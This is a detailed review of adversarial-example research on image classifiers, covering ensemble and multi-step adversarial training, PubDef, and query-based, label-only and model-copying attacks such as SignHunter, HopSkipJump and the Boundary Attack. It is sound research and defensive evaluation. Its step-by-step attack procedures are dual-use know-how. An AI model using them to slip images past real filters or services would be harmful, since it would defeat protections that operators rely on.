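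Random-direction estimates can do something similar. With directions from a normal distribution, the average estimate is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the score, in which each point takes the average score of its random neighbours. A larger δ means more smoothing. For the earlier example of a margin with a sine ripple, the smoothed slope at the original image is

−1 + 2·exp(−(100δ)²/2)

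With δ = 0.01 this is about +0.21, which still sends the attacker the wrong way. Raising δ to 0.02 makes it about −0.73, which sends the attacker the right way.

Measuring one brightness value at a time gives much less smoothing. Changing a single value by 16 steps moves the image about as far, in Euclidean distance, as changing all 268,203 values by 0.03 of a step. An attack like ZOO therefore stays close to the original image while it measures, and is likely to recover the misleading gradient. The random first step that Tramèr and colleagues proposed would help such an attack.

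The scores do not change linearly, so a longer step has a drawback. According to *You Only Query Once* (2021), a large δ biases the estimate, while a small one makes it unstable. Hayes (2018), in *A Note on Hyperparameters in Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect on 1,000 images from the NIPS contest, with perturbations of up to 0.05. The attacker had to make the classifier output its least likely class, using at most a million queries.

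| Estimate, using random directions of +1 and −1 | δ | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides of the image | 0.01 | 100% | 14,586 |
| Both sides of the image | 0.0001 | 100% | 19,916 |
| One side only | 0.01 | 9.88% | 50,206 |
| One side only | 0.0001 | 99.89% | 10,244 |

The one-sided estimate compares f(x + δu) with f(x), so any curvature in the score between the two points distorts the estimated slope. The two-sided estimate compares f(x + δu) with f(x − δu). Curvature shifts the score by about the same amount at both points, so most of its effect cancels. This probably explains why the long step ruined the one-sided estimate but slightly improved the two-sided one.

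The attack in the table that requires the least work would also be hard to use against a real service. Its δ of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a brightness step, and ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the picture would erase the change. An attacker who has to upload such files must change each value by at least one whole step, which favours longer probes, whose results masking is less likely to distort.

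### Tests on ensemble-trained networks

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested SignHunter on ens4, which they described in 2019 as "secure against substitute-model attacks", meaning transfer attacks. This was already out of date, because Dong and colleagues had fooled ens4 with 40.3% of their transferred examples in 2017.

They used 10,000 random ImageNet images and a budget of 16/256, as Tramèr and colleagues had done. The network misclassified 26.73% of these images before any attack, 40.61% after 20 queries per image, and 90.75% after 1,000. Among the images the network had initially classified correctly, the attack succeeded on about 19% within 20 queries and 87% within 1,000.

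Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compare the 40.61% with the 33.4% that Tramèr and colleagues reported for the strongest of their 20 transferred attacks. This overstates the difference a little, because the network's error rate on clean images was 24.2% in the earlier test. The attack with twenty queries still did more damage than any of the transferred attacks, with a success rate of 19% compared with 12% for the strongest of them.

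The early perturbations must have been very coarse. Twenty queries cover the whole picture, its halves, quarters and eighths, and the first few sixteenths. If the program lists the brightness values row by row, as is usual, an eighth is a horizontal band about 37 pixels high, so the attacker was brightening or darkening broad bands of the photograph. By 1,000 queries, the blocks were down to about half a row of pixels. Such patterns look quite unlike the fine-grained perturbations that ens4 had learned to resist, which may be partly why they worked.

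SignHunter, which doesn't use the model's weights, also did far better than a single-step attack that does. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, Step-LL on ens4's own gradient produced an error rate of 43.3%, less than half of what SignHunter reached after 1,000 queries. Resistance to one gradient step, even an accurate one, is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can try many full-length changes and see the score for each.

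The result shows that ens4 was not safe when it returned scores, but it does not show whether ens4's training slowed the attack. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly's test on an ordinary Inception v3 used a smaller perturbation budget and a much higher query limit, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. They did not attack the Inception v3 trained only on its own adversarial examples, so it is unknown whether less masking made ens4's scores more useful to an attacker. SignHunter's long probes would be a poor test of whether masking matters. An attack with very small steps should show a larger difference between the two networks, if there is one.

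Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack also succeeded against ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet. GenAttack aims at one chosen wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. Dong and colleagues' transfer attack had already succeeded against the defence, so GenAttack was at most the first successful black-box attack on it to use queries, although Alzantot and colleagues believed it was the first of any kind.

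These results are thin evidence for judging a defence. Two different kinds of score-based attack succeeded, but each result comes from the team that presented the attack. SignHunter's figures cover only one of the three ensemble-trained ImageNet networks, at two query counts. Neither result gives an operator a good estimate of how many extra queries the training forces an attacker to make.

An attacker who combines queries with transfer can also reuse the transferred examples that fail. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* found that these make better starting points for a score-based attack than the original images. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from them cut the average number of queries against ordinary networks by more than 75%. On ImageNet, where the attacker wanted a specific wrong label, transfer alone succeeded 3.4% of the time and the combination succeeded nearly always. Using the local models'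 gradients to guide the search did not help, because they were almost at right angles to the target's gradients.

If ensemble adversarial training stops a transferred example just short of the boundary between classes, an attacker who can read the scores could still save many queries by starting from that example. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* did not set out to measure this for ensemble-trained networks.

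The same network, ens4, appears in several of the transfer studies, so a rough comparison is possible.

| Attack on ens4 | Queries per image before the final attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest of 20 transferred attacks, 2017 | 0 | 12% |
| SignHunter, 2019 | 20 | 19% |
| Momentum, six source networks, 2017 | 0 | 40% |
| SignHunter, 2019 | 1,000 | 87% |
| Three transformations and trial steps, four ordinary source networks, 2022 | 0 | 97% |

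The studies used different images, and the two later transfer attacks were tested only on photographs that several networks had labelled correctly. In 2019, an operator could have made ens4 considerably safer by hiding its scores, since SignHunter cannot run without them. By 2022, an attacker with four freely available networks could do better without any scores than SignHunter did with 1,000 queries.

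## 2018 onwards: multi-step training and training against public models

Ensemble adversarial training lost most of its protection to attacks that appeared after Tramèr and colleagues tested it. Many other defences also failed against newer attacks, often soon after publication. From 2018, researchers therefore began to expect new defences to withstand attackers who had studied them. A slower form of adversarial training did better against such attackers.

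### Attacks built for one defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to be robust to attackers who have the model's weights, but none had a proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise unusable. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

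One of the six was the random resizing and padding that had come second in the NIPS contest. Its designers had attacked it using a small, fixed set of resizings, which left an Inception v3 with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients* instead drew new resizings at every step and averaged the gradient over them:

g = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

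Here each tᵢ is a new random resizing. The resulting perturbation works for nearly all resizings, so the attacker does not need to know which one the classifier will use. Accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 8/255.

Under the paper's strict definition, an adaptive attack is one built after the designers have fixed every detail of the defence. The attacker knows all those details and is limited only by the threat model (the stated rules on what an attacker knows and may do). The paper also argues that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries to the model.

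By 2020, nearly every new defence came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen of these defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them using existing techniques. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

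One of the thirteen defences kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the others to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which values are kept, so the scores change abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker. The designers intended this effect, which is much like the rippled margin that single-step training can produce by accident.

Neither paper tested ensemble adversarial training. *Obfuscated Gradients* left it out because the method was claimed to be secure only against black-box attacks, and all thirteen defences in the 2020 paper were presented as robust to white-box attacks. A white-box test would have added little, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reported that multi-step attacks using the weights defeated their networks.

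The adaptive standard still applies to a black-box claim. An attacker without the weights may know how the operator trained the network and can use that knowledge to choose source models and design a transfer attack. Tramèr and colleagues assumed an attacker with this knowledge, but the 20 attacks they ran were general methods that did not use it. Their main threat model also ruled out queries, which *Obfuscated Gradients* would have required them to allow. The later transfer attacks came closer to an adaptive test, and the networks did badly against them.

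White-box tests are useful even to an operator who worries only about black-box attackers. An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can, so accuracy under the worst possible white-box attack is a lower bound on accuracy under any black-box attack with the same budget. A black-box test covers only the attacks it includes. In practice, testers can only estimate the lower bound, because a better white-box attack might reduce accuracy further.

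### Multi-step adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues still trained the network on examples made on itself, but searched for those examples more thoroughly. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

x₍ₜ₊₁₎ = clip(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

where "clip" moves any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge. The network can still lower its loss by making the attack fail, but it would have to mislead the attack at many points along its path, and from a different start each time.

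Multi-step training was one of two defences in the ICLR survey that did not rely on broken gradients. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network kept 47% accuracy, and the survey's attacks did not invalidate its designers' claims. The other defence was cascade adversarial training, which partly resembles the ensemble method because it makes multi-step examples on one network and uses them to train another. At about 4/255, it kept roughly 16% accuracy against an attacker who had the network's weights, compared with more than 70% for multi-step training. At least against this attacker, training on stored examples from another network was much less effective than searching for new examples on the network being trained.

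The fresh search requires a lot of computation. With ten steps, each image needs ten forward and backward passes to make the adversarial example and one more to update the weights, while ordinary training needs only one in total. Kurakin and colleagues had tried multi-step examples on ImageNet in 2016 and gained nothing from them.

By 2019, Xie and others had made multi-step training work on ImageNet. In the April 2020 revision of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the resulting models had "plausible and non-negligible robustness" to white-box attacks, and that this superseded the results of ensemble adversarial training. They described multi-step training as the state of the art for resisting a fixed type of perturbation, whether or not the model's weights were secret. They added that defences with mathematical guarantees had been extended to ImageNet, which they had thought out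 of reach in 2018.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists the accuracy of several such networks under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. The figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose ImageNet budget is 4/255, a quarter of the budget in most tests of the ensemble-trained networks.

| Network | Parameters | Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
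|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | Standard adversarial | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | Standard adversarial | 35.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 69 million | Standard adversarial | 38.1% |
| Swin-L (a vision transformer) | 197 million | Adversarial, with pretraining and heavy data augmentation | 59.6% |

The first three rows support Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that larger networks might be necessary. The network in the last row led the leaderboard when *RobustBlack* appeared. It combines a different design, a larger size and a better training recipe, so the table cannot show how much each contributed.

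### Single-step training with a random start

Two later methods tried to get the benefit of multi-step training with less computation. "Free" adversarial training, from 2019, uses one backward pass to compute gradients for both the pixels and the weights. It processes each batch several times in a row, updating the perturbation and the weights together each time, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the data. Even so, according to *Fast is better than free* (2020), by Wong and others, it took more than ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, compared with minutes and hours for ordinary training.

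Wong and others suspected that "free" training worked mainly because each perturbation started from a non-zero value left over from the previous batch. They tested this by returning to FGSM and starting it from a random point. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes the resulting performance as comparable to that of PGD training, even against strong attackers.

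This was surprising because Tramèr and colleagues had tried something similar on handwritten digits. After their first attempts failed, they trained a classifier that correctly labelled more than 90% of examples from their random-step attack, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step PGD attack.

In 2020, they attributed the new result to careful tuning of the step size and to early stopping. Early stopping helps because a network can grow more robust for much of training, then late in training learn weights that make the single-step attack produce weak examples. An engineer can detect this by regularly running a multi-step attack on held-out images, and can then keep the weights saved before accuracy under that attack collapsed.

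A random start makes that shortcut harder to learn but does not rule it out. In the earlier example of a rippled margin, the gradient points the right way from two thirds of random starting points, so most training examples would still expose the weakness. Training would miss it only if the gradient were misleading across much of the permitted range.

If single-step training can resist white-box attacks, changing where the attack starts can be enough to deal with the shortcut, without taking examples from other networks.

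### Multi-step training without access to the weights

*RobustBlack* also tests how well these networks resist attackers who lack the weights. Djilani and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Nine of the eleven attacks relied only on transfer, including the momentum, resizing and shifting methods that had worked on the ensemble-trained networks. The other two, BASES and TREMBA, combined source models with queries that return scores.

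BASES attacks several source models together and uses the target's scores to weight them. It typically needs fewer than five queries to fool an ordinary network. TREMBA trains a network to generate perturbations, then uses queries to search for good values of the few numbers that control its output.

| Attack | Success rate, ordinary ResNet-50 | Success rate, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
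| BASES | 81.1% | Below 4% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% | 3.6% |

Every attack fooled the adversarially trained network on fewer than 4% of images. TREMBA, the most successful, barely improved on the 2.8% achieved by the shifting attack from 2019. When Djilani and colleagues raised the perturbation budget of BASES and TREMBA to 16/255, both attacks still did much worse on this network than on the ordinary one.

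In a revised version of their paper, Djilani and colleagues report that LGV, a strong transfer attack, succeeded 87.39% of the time against an ordinary network but 2.17% of the time against an adversarially trained network from 2020. In the first version, LGV fooled the ordinary network less than 40% of the time, so the size of the drop depends on the set-up. In both versions, attacks made on ordinary source models rarely succeed at this budget against networks trained with multi-step attacks.

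These rates are low partly because the source models were poorly chosen. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of a ResNet-50 of this kind to 35% at the same budget, so the black-box attacks missed adversarial examples for many images. When Djilani and colleagues used robust networks as sources, success rates rose by 6.49 percentage points on average. The success rate of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55% against the most robust targets. Publishing a robust network therefore gives attackers a better source model, and none of the top 20 ImageNet defences on the leaderboard had taken this into account.

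Multi-step training also did well against a score-based attack that uses no source models. In *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023), an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 63.0% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures and 57.6% after the Square Attack made 1,000 queries per picture. The attack's success rate was therefore about 9%, compared with about 78% against an undefended network.

The adversarially trained network was less accurate on clean pictures. It made 174 more mistakes per 1,000 ImageNet photographs than the undefended network in those tests, which classified 80.4% correctly. Ensemble adversarial training had added between 6 and 22 mistakes per 1,000.

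### Training against public models

Sitawarin and colleagues consider this drawback unacceptable and the white-box attacker unrealistic. They propose that operators first use every other available safeguard, such as keeping the weights secret, limiting queries, watching for suspicious activity and returning only labels. Operators would then train the model to resist the attacks these measures cannot stop.

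The main remaining attack is one crafted on a public model. In their threat model, the attacker can download any public model for the same task and run known attacks on it, but cannot train a model or send long series of queries. They argue that this model of the attacker suits authentication and malware detection, where one failed attempt may expose the attacker.

Their defence, PubDef, also trains one network on adversarial examples from fixed models, but it differs from ensemble adversarial training in three ways. It makes the examples with multi-step PGD instead of a single step. It makes none of them on the network being trained, so that network can no longer reduce its training loss by masking its gradient. Its fixed models also include robust ones, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used only ordinary networks.

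Sitawarin and colleagues describe a game in which the attacker picks a source model and an attack, and the defender picks a network. In a small version with four sources, they trained four networks, each against one source. Choosing among these networks at random, using the optimal probabilities, gave an expected accuracy of 73.0%. A single network trained against all four sources scored between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the attacker's source.

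#### Choosing the source models

PubDef uses one public model from each of four groups, defined by how the models were trained: ordinary training, adversarial training with a limit on the change to each brightness value, adversarial training with a limit on the overall size of the change, and training to cope with corruptions such as blur and noise. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it uses only three groups, because the researchers could not find public models trained with a limit on the overall size of the change.

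The initial choice is the most robust public model from each robust group, plus any one ordinary model. A network is trained against these models and then attacked from every other public model. If one of those does more damage than the chosen model from its group, it replaces that model. This happened once for CIFAR-100, once for ImageNet and never for CIFAR-10.

The number of source models mattered little, and far less than the kind of model. On CIFAR-10, using up to 24 source models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

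| Sources used in training, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|
| One from each group | 88.6% |
| No ordinary model | 83.4% |
| No model trained with a limit per brightness value | 80.6% |
| No model trained with a limit on overall size | 60.1% |
| No model trained on corruptions | 56.9% |

Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that using a variety of fixed models added little. They used ordinary networks, the group that PubDef could most easily omit. Training against a corruption-robust model also gave good protection against attacks from ordinary models, but training against ordinary models did not give good protection against attacks from corruption-robust ones. Tramèr and colleagues could not have found this difference, because they varied the networks' designs but not the kind of training.

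#### Results under transfer attacks

The main test used 24 public models and 11 attack methods, which makes 264 transfer attacks. The figures below are for the most damaging of these.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked | CIFAR-100, clean / attacked | ImageNet, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best comparable multi-step network | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
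| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef is ahead in every column, but the comparison on two of the data sets looks unfair to multi-step training. The ImageNet baseline and one of the 24 source models are both ResNet-50s by Salman and others. If they are the same network, as seems likely, the "transfer" attack on the baseline was a white-box attack. This would explain why the baseline's 36.2% is close to the 35.0% that such a network keeps under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 baseline also appears to be one of the source models.

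An operator who trained a network in the same way but kept the weights secret could expect higher accuracy under attack. *RobustBlack* reports a success rate of 3.6% for attacks from ordinary sources. At that rate, a network with 63% clean accuracy would keep about 61% under attack, nearly as much as PubDef. It would keep less against attacks from robust sources. None of this affects PubDef's advantage in clean accuracy. It also does not affect the CIFAR-10 result, because that baseline is not among the sources.

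PubDef trained on only three of the 264 attacks on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 70.6% under those three and 63.0% under the worst of the rest, so most of the resistance carried over. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that transferred examples cover only a small part of the space within the budget. The evidence for this is mixed, since perturbations from different adversarially trained models had a directional similarity of about 0.23, but those from different ordinary models had only 0.04.

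The results may also slightly overstate the carry-over, because the procedure for choosing sources appears to use the same pool of models as the final test. This cannot have affected the CIFAR-10 results, where no source was replaced.

PubDef also needs less computation than multi-step training, because it can generate all its adversarial examples before training starts. If one pass through the data takes time T with multi-step training, 50 passes take 50T. PubDef takes 16T to generate four versions of each image from four sources, then 0.2T per pass, for a total of 26T over 50 passes. Each further network trained on the same examples takes 10T.

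#### White-box and query attacks

An attacker who has the weights can reduce PubDef's accuracy to 0% with enough PGD steps. Score-based attacks are also a problem, and the figures below show accuracy under one of them, the Square Attack.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 100 / 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 100 / 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 36.6% / 0.2% | 49.9% / 17.9% |
| Multi-step training | 77.9% / 67.3% | 58.4% / 57.6% |
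| PubDef | 55.2% / 8.8% | 55.1% / 32.3% |

PubDef slows the attack compared with an undefended network, but 1,000 queries still overcome most of its protection on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its final accuracy was 0.3%, below the undefended network's 1.8%.

Sitawarin and colleagues then added random noise to each incoming CIFAR-10 picture, with a standard deviation of about five brightness steps. With this noise, PubDef had 79.8% accuracy after 1,000 queries and the multi-step network had 78.9%. But the noise also lowered PubDef's clean accuracy from 96.1% to 88.9%, which removed most of its lead over multi-step training. An attacker who knows about the noise could also submit each candidate several times and average the scores. Averaging four submissions would halve the random error but require four times as many queries.

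Independent tests of PubDef are hard to find, so these results come from the team that built it, which did not try some obvious adaptive attacks in its transfer tests. None of the 24 source models was trained with PubDef, but if someone published a PubDef network, attackers could use it as a closely related source. Attacking four sources together was weaker than using the best single source, leaving 91.7% accuracy instead of 88.6%. Tramèr and colleagues had also gained nothing from attacking several models together, but later multi-step attacks on their networks did benefit from it. Sitawarin and colleagues left more sophisticated ensemble attacks for future work.

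### Deploying several networks trained to differ

Another approach is to deploy several networks trained to have different weaknesses, so that an example that fools one is less likely to fool the rest. DVERGE, from 2020, trains each network on adversarial examples made on the others and makes their internal features less alike. TRS, from 2021, penalises networks whose gradients are large or point in similar directions. Sitawarin and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10 with their public-model attacks, where DVERGE kept 33.4% accuracy and TRS 30.1%. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 59.6% and 66.7%, still below the 68.8% of a single network given multi-step training. These attacks were not designed for ensembles, so an adaptive attacker might do better. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks that circumvented thirteen defences, including Ensemble Diversity, an earlier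 defence of this type.

### Whether black-box robustness is worth having alone

The main argument for the narrower goal is that most users of a classifier are not attackers, and multi-step training makes the service worse for all of them. For an operator who only wants to minimise the total number of mistakes, transfer attacks must make up at least 32% of incoming pictures before multi-step training beats having no defence, going by the ImageNet figures for PubDef's tests. The threshold would still be about 22% if the multi-step-trained network kept 61% accuracy under attack. For PubDef, it is about 3%.

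The weak point in this argument is its reliance on secrecy. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that attackers can recover the weights of a model that runs on users' devices, and cite the reverse engineering of Google's phishing filter and Tesla's Autopilot. They also accept that a well-funded attacker could collect data, have the target model label it and train a private source model. PubDef's accuracy can fall to zero if an attacker obtains its weights, whereas a multi-step network's white-box accuracy is measured against attackers who already have the weights.

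Black-box results can also become outdated. The best transfer attack on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 succeeded on about 9% of images in 2017 and on more than 90% a few years later, although the network had not changed. An operator relying on the 2017 figure would have had no warning of this increase. White-box results can become outdated too, as the thirteen broken defences show, but multi-step training has held up far better under white-box tests.

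*RobustBlack* also reports that networks built to withstand AutoAttack tended to resist black-box attacks, so pursuing white-box robustness helps black-box defenders too. This weakens the original case for ensemble adversarial training, which assumed that white-box robustness was out of reach on ImageNet. The remaining reason to train against other models' examples is that it preserves accuracy on ordinary pictures. Such training is a reasonable choice for a service that keeps its weights on its own servers and would lose customers over a 17-point drop in accuracy, provided that the operator retests the defence as transfer attacks improve. The service also has to control what attackers learn from queries, because PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.1% to 8.8% when an attacker could read the scores from 1,000 queries.

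## 2018 onwards: returning only the label, or fewer and coarser scores

In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that their gradient-estimation attack "does not apply" when queries return only the predicted label. But in the same paragraph they cited another attack that needs only labels, which Nicolas Papernot, a co-author of their paper, had helped invent.

Attackers who see only the label can train a local copy of the target, as Papernot's team did. They can also follow the boundary between two labels or estimate a score by counting labels.

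### Following the boundary between two labels

Small changes to a confidently classified photograph leave its label unchanged, so Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, worked inwards from a picture that the target already misclassified. If any wrong label will do, their Boundary Attack starts from random noise. If the attacker wants one particular label, it starts from a photograph of that class. It then repeats four steps:

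1. Draw a random change whose size is a small fraction of the current distance to the original.
2. Adjust the change so that the picture moves sideways, staying at the same distance from the original.
3. Move the result slightly towards the original.
4. Query the target, and keep the new picture only if its label is still wrong.

The attack also adjusts its step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of those steps should keep the wrong label. When the share is much lower, the attack shortens the sideways steps. It adjusts the steps towards the original in a similar way and stops once they are almost zero.

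On an ordinary ResNet-50, the attack ended with smaller changes than the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong white-box method, but needed about 1.2 million queries per picture. The final changes had a median squared size of 10⁻⁷ per brightness value, equivalent to about 0.08 of a brightness step, so most of the queries refined a change that nobody could see. In practice, an attacker who may change each value by 16 steps can stop much earlier.

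Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by learning from the rejected pictures too. Each round of their attack has three parts. It first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the stretch between the misclassified picture and the original. From the boundary, it submits many copies, each moved slightly in a random direction u, and averages the directions according to the answers:

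ĝ = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu)·u

Here B is the number of copies, and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is the original label. The attack then moves in the direction ĝ, further into the misclassified region, halving the step until the label at the new point is wrong. The next round starts by searching for the boundary again, and the boundary point it finds should be closer to the original input.

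This works at the boundary because the margin there is zero, so the label of each copy shows whether that direction raises or lowers it. Suppose a picture has two brightness values, and the wrong class's margin over the original class changes with slopes of 3 and −1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) produce a wrong label, while (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) do not. Multiplying each direction by 1 if the label is wrong and by −1 if it is not, then averaging, gives (1, 0). Scores for the same four copies would have given (3, −1). The labels show only the sign of each change, so the estimate misses the smaller slope until the attacker tries more directions.

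The attack uses 100 copies in the first round and more in later ones, so 1,000 queries allow only about five rounds. Chen and colleagues tested it against a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures. The table shows their results converted into brightness steps. Each figure is the median, across the pictures, of the largest change to any value.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
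|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 67 | 60 | 8 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Boundary Attack, one chosen label | 157 | 152 | 83 |
| HopSkipJump, one chosen label | 84 | 56 | 23 |

The comparison disadvantages the Boundary Attack, which minimises the overall size of the change rather than the largest change to one value. The second row shows that, with a budget of 16/255, an attacker who sees only labels can fool this network on about half of the pictures within 1,000 queries. SignHunter, which uses scores, averaged 579 queries with a slightly smaller budget and failed on only 2% of pictures. The networks and pictures differ, and HopSkipJump would need more queries to fool nearly all of the pictures than to fool half. Even so, when any wrong label will do, hiding the scores seems to multiply the number of queries needed by a modest factor. Forcing one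 chosen label is much harder, and after 20,000 queries the typical change was still above 16 steps.

Chen and colleagues also compared HopSkipJump with white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, it needed 5,000 to 10,000 queries to force a chosen label with changes about as small as those of the white-box attacks. On ImageNet, it matched them after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but HopSkipJump could produce any wrong label, while the white-box attacks had to produce a chosen one. When both had to produce a chosen label, 25,000 queries were not enough for HopSkipJump to match them.

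These results suggest that ensemble-trained networks would also be vulnerable to a label-only attacker who can make many queries. Multi-step white-box attacks on those networks find adversarial examples within the perturbation budget for most pictures, and a label-only attack that is nearly as effective should find them too. Gradient masking is unlikely to help much. In the earlier example of the rippled margin, an attacker who approaches from the misclassified side only has to find where the label changes, and the ripple barely moves that point.

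The published query counts depend on a target that accepts very small changes in brightness. On a picture of this size, HopSkipJump changes each brightness value by less than a ten-thousandth of one level when it estimates a direction. A model running on the researchers' own machine accepts such inputs, but ordinary image files store brightness in whole levels, so a service that takes them would receive identical copies. The attacker would have to make larger changes, and Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error in the estimated direction that grows with the square of the change's size.

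### Rebuilding a score from noisy copies

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the 2018 paper that introduced the NES attack, describes a way to compute a stand-in score from labels alone. The attacker adds a little random noise to each of several copies of a picture and counts how many get the desired label. If 30 of 50 copies are labelled "dog", the desired label, the stand-in score is 0.6. If a small change to the picture raises the count to 35, the score rises to 0.7 and the change probably helped. The attacker can then use these scores to estimate a gradient, as if they were real scores.

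The counts are noisy. With 50 copies and a true share of 0.6, the measured share is typically off by about 0.07, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 could easily be due to chance. The method also works only when the picture is near the boundary, since otherwise all 50 copies get the same label.

The attack therefore starts with a photograph of the chosen class and alternates between two steps. It moves the image as close to the original as it can without losing the chosen label, then uses the estimated gradient to make that label more secure so that the image can move closer again. If the service returns a ranked list of labels without scores, the attacker can also measure how far the chosen label has risen in the list.

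This attack made an ordinary Inception v3 assign a randomly chosen target label to 90 of 100 pictures, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and a median of 2.7 million queries. Almost all of those queries come from replacing each score with 50 labels. Each gradient estimate uses 50 scores, so without scores it takes 2,500 queries.

### Training a copy on the returned labels

The attack that Tramèr and colleagues cited comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. It uses queries to build a local model that imitates the target and then runs a transfer attack from it. The attacker needs a few representative pictures to begin with and proceeds as follows:

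1. Query the target for the label of each picture.
2. Train the local model on the labelled pictures.
3. Make a new version of each picture by changing it in the direction that most affects the local model's score for its label.
4. Add the new pictures to the collection and go back to the first step.

For a picture x that the target has labelled y, the third step computes

x′ = x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_y(x))

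where F_y is the local model's score for class y and λ is the step size. The formula resembles FGSM, but the purpose is to choose informative queries. Pictures along these directions are more likely to lie near a boundary, where the target's label shows the local model something it does not already know.

The collection doubles in each round, so n starting pictures and ρ rounds take n·2^ρ queries. With 100 pictures and six rounds, that is 6,400. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) slows the growth by doubling the collection only for the first σ rounds, then adding κ randomly selected pictures per round, for a total of n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). If the doubling stops after three of the six rounds and each later round adds 400 pictures, the total falls to 2,000 queries.

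Once an attacker has built a local copy of the model with 6,400 queries, the copy can supply adversarial examples for any number of pictures, whereas HopSkipJump needs new queries for each one. For someone who wants to get 10,000 pictures past a filter, the copy takes less than one query per picture. Limiting queries about similar pictures may not prevent the copying, because the attacker can spread the queries over many different ones.

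The target model does not have to be differentiable. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the method also worked on decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and a neural network that recognised German traffic signs. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives success rates of 96.19% against a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google.

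The two hosted classifiers were relatively easy targets. The Google service trained models on customers' own data, and Papernot's team had given it small data sets such as MNIST. A classifier that distinguishes ten digits is much easier to copy than one that distinguishes thousands of kinds of object. Brendel and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had shown the method to work on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and in 2023 Suya and colleagues wrote that such copying methods still fail on complex image tasks. Newer methods that generate their own training pictures do better, but one needed at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 model.

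An attacker with suitable pictures does not need synthetic ones, as in the test by Mahmood's team that relabelled an existing training set. Ensemble adversarial training most directly affects this kind of attack, because the attack's last step is a transfer, but it gives little protection against the newer transfer methods.

### A contest with 1,000 labels per picture

*Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 contest that rewarded attackers for combining these methods. Attack programs could query each defended classifier up to 1,000 times per picture and saw only labels. They had to find the smallest change, by overall size, that produced a wrong label. The pictures were 64 by 64 pixels and came from 200 classes.

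Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann won the track in which any wrong label counted. They ran two white-box attacks on each of eleven local models, which gave 22 directions in which to change a picture. For each direction, their program queried the target to find the smallest change that altered the label. It then took the smallest of the 22 changes and reduced it further with the Boundary Attack. Labels used this way strengthen a transfer attack, because the attacker can learn from them which local model suits the target and how large the change must be.

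Two of the eleven local models were trained with ensemble adversarial training and four with another kind of adversarial training. Rony and Hafemann observed that attacks made on adversarially trained models transferred better. In the example they show, the target was also adversarially trained.

The runners-up in the same track, Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, also began with a transferred example and then followed the boundary. They saved queries by drawing random changes on a coarse grid of 300 numbers and enlarging them to cover the middle of the picture, instead of choosing all 12,288 brightness values separately. This made the changes smooth and placed them where the main object usually is.

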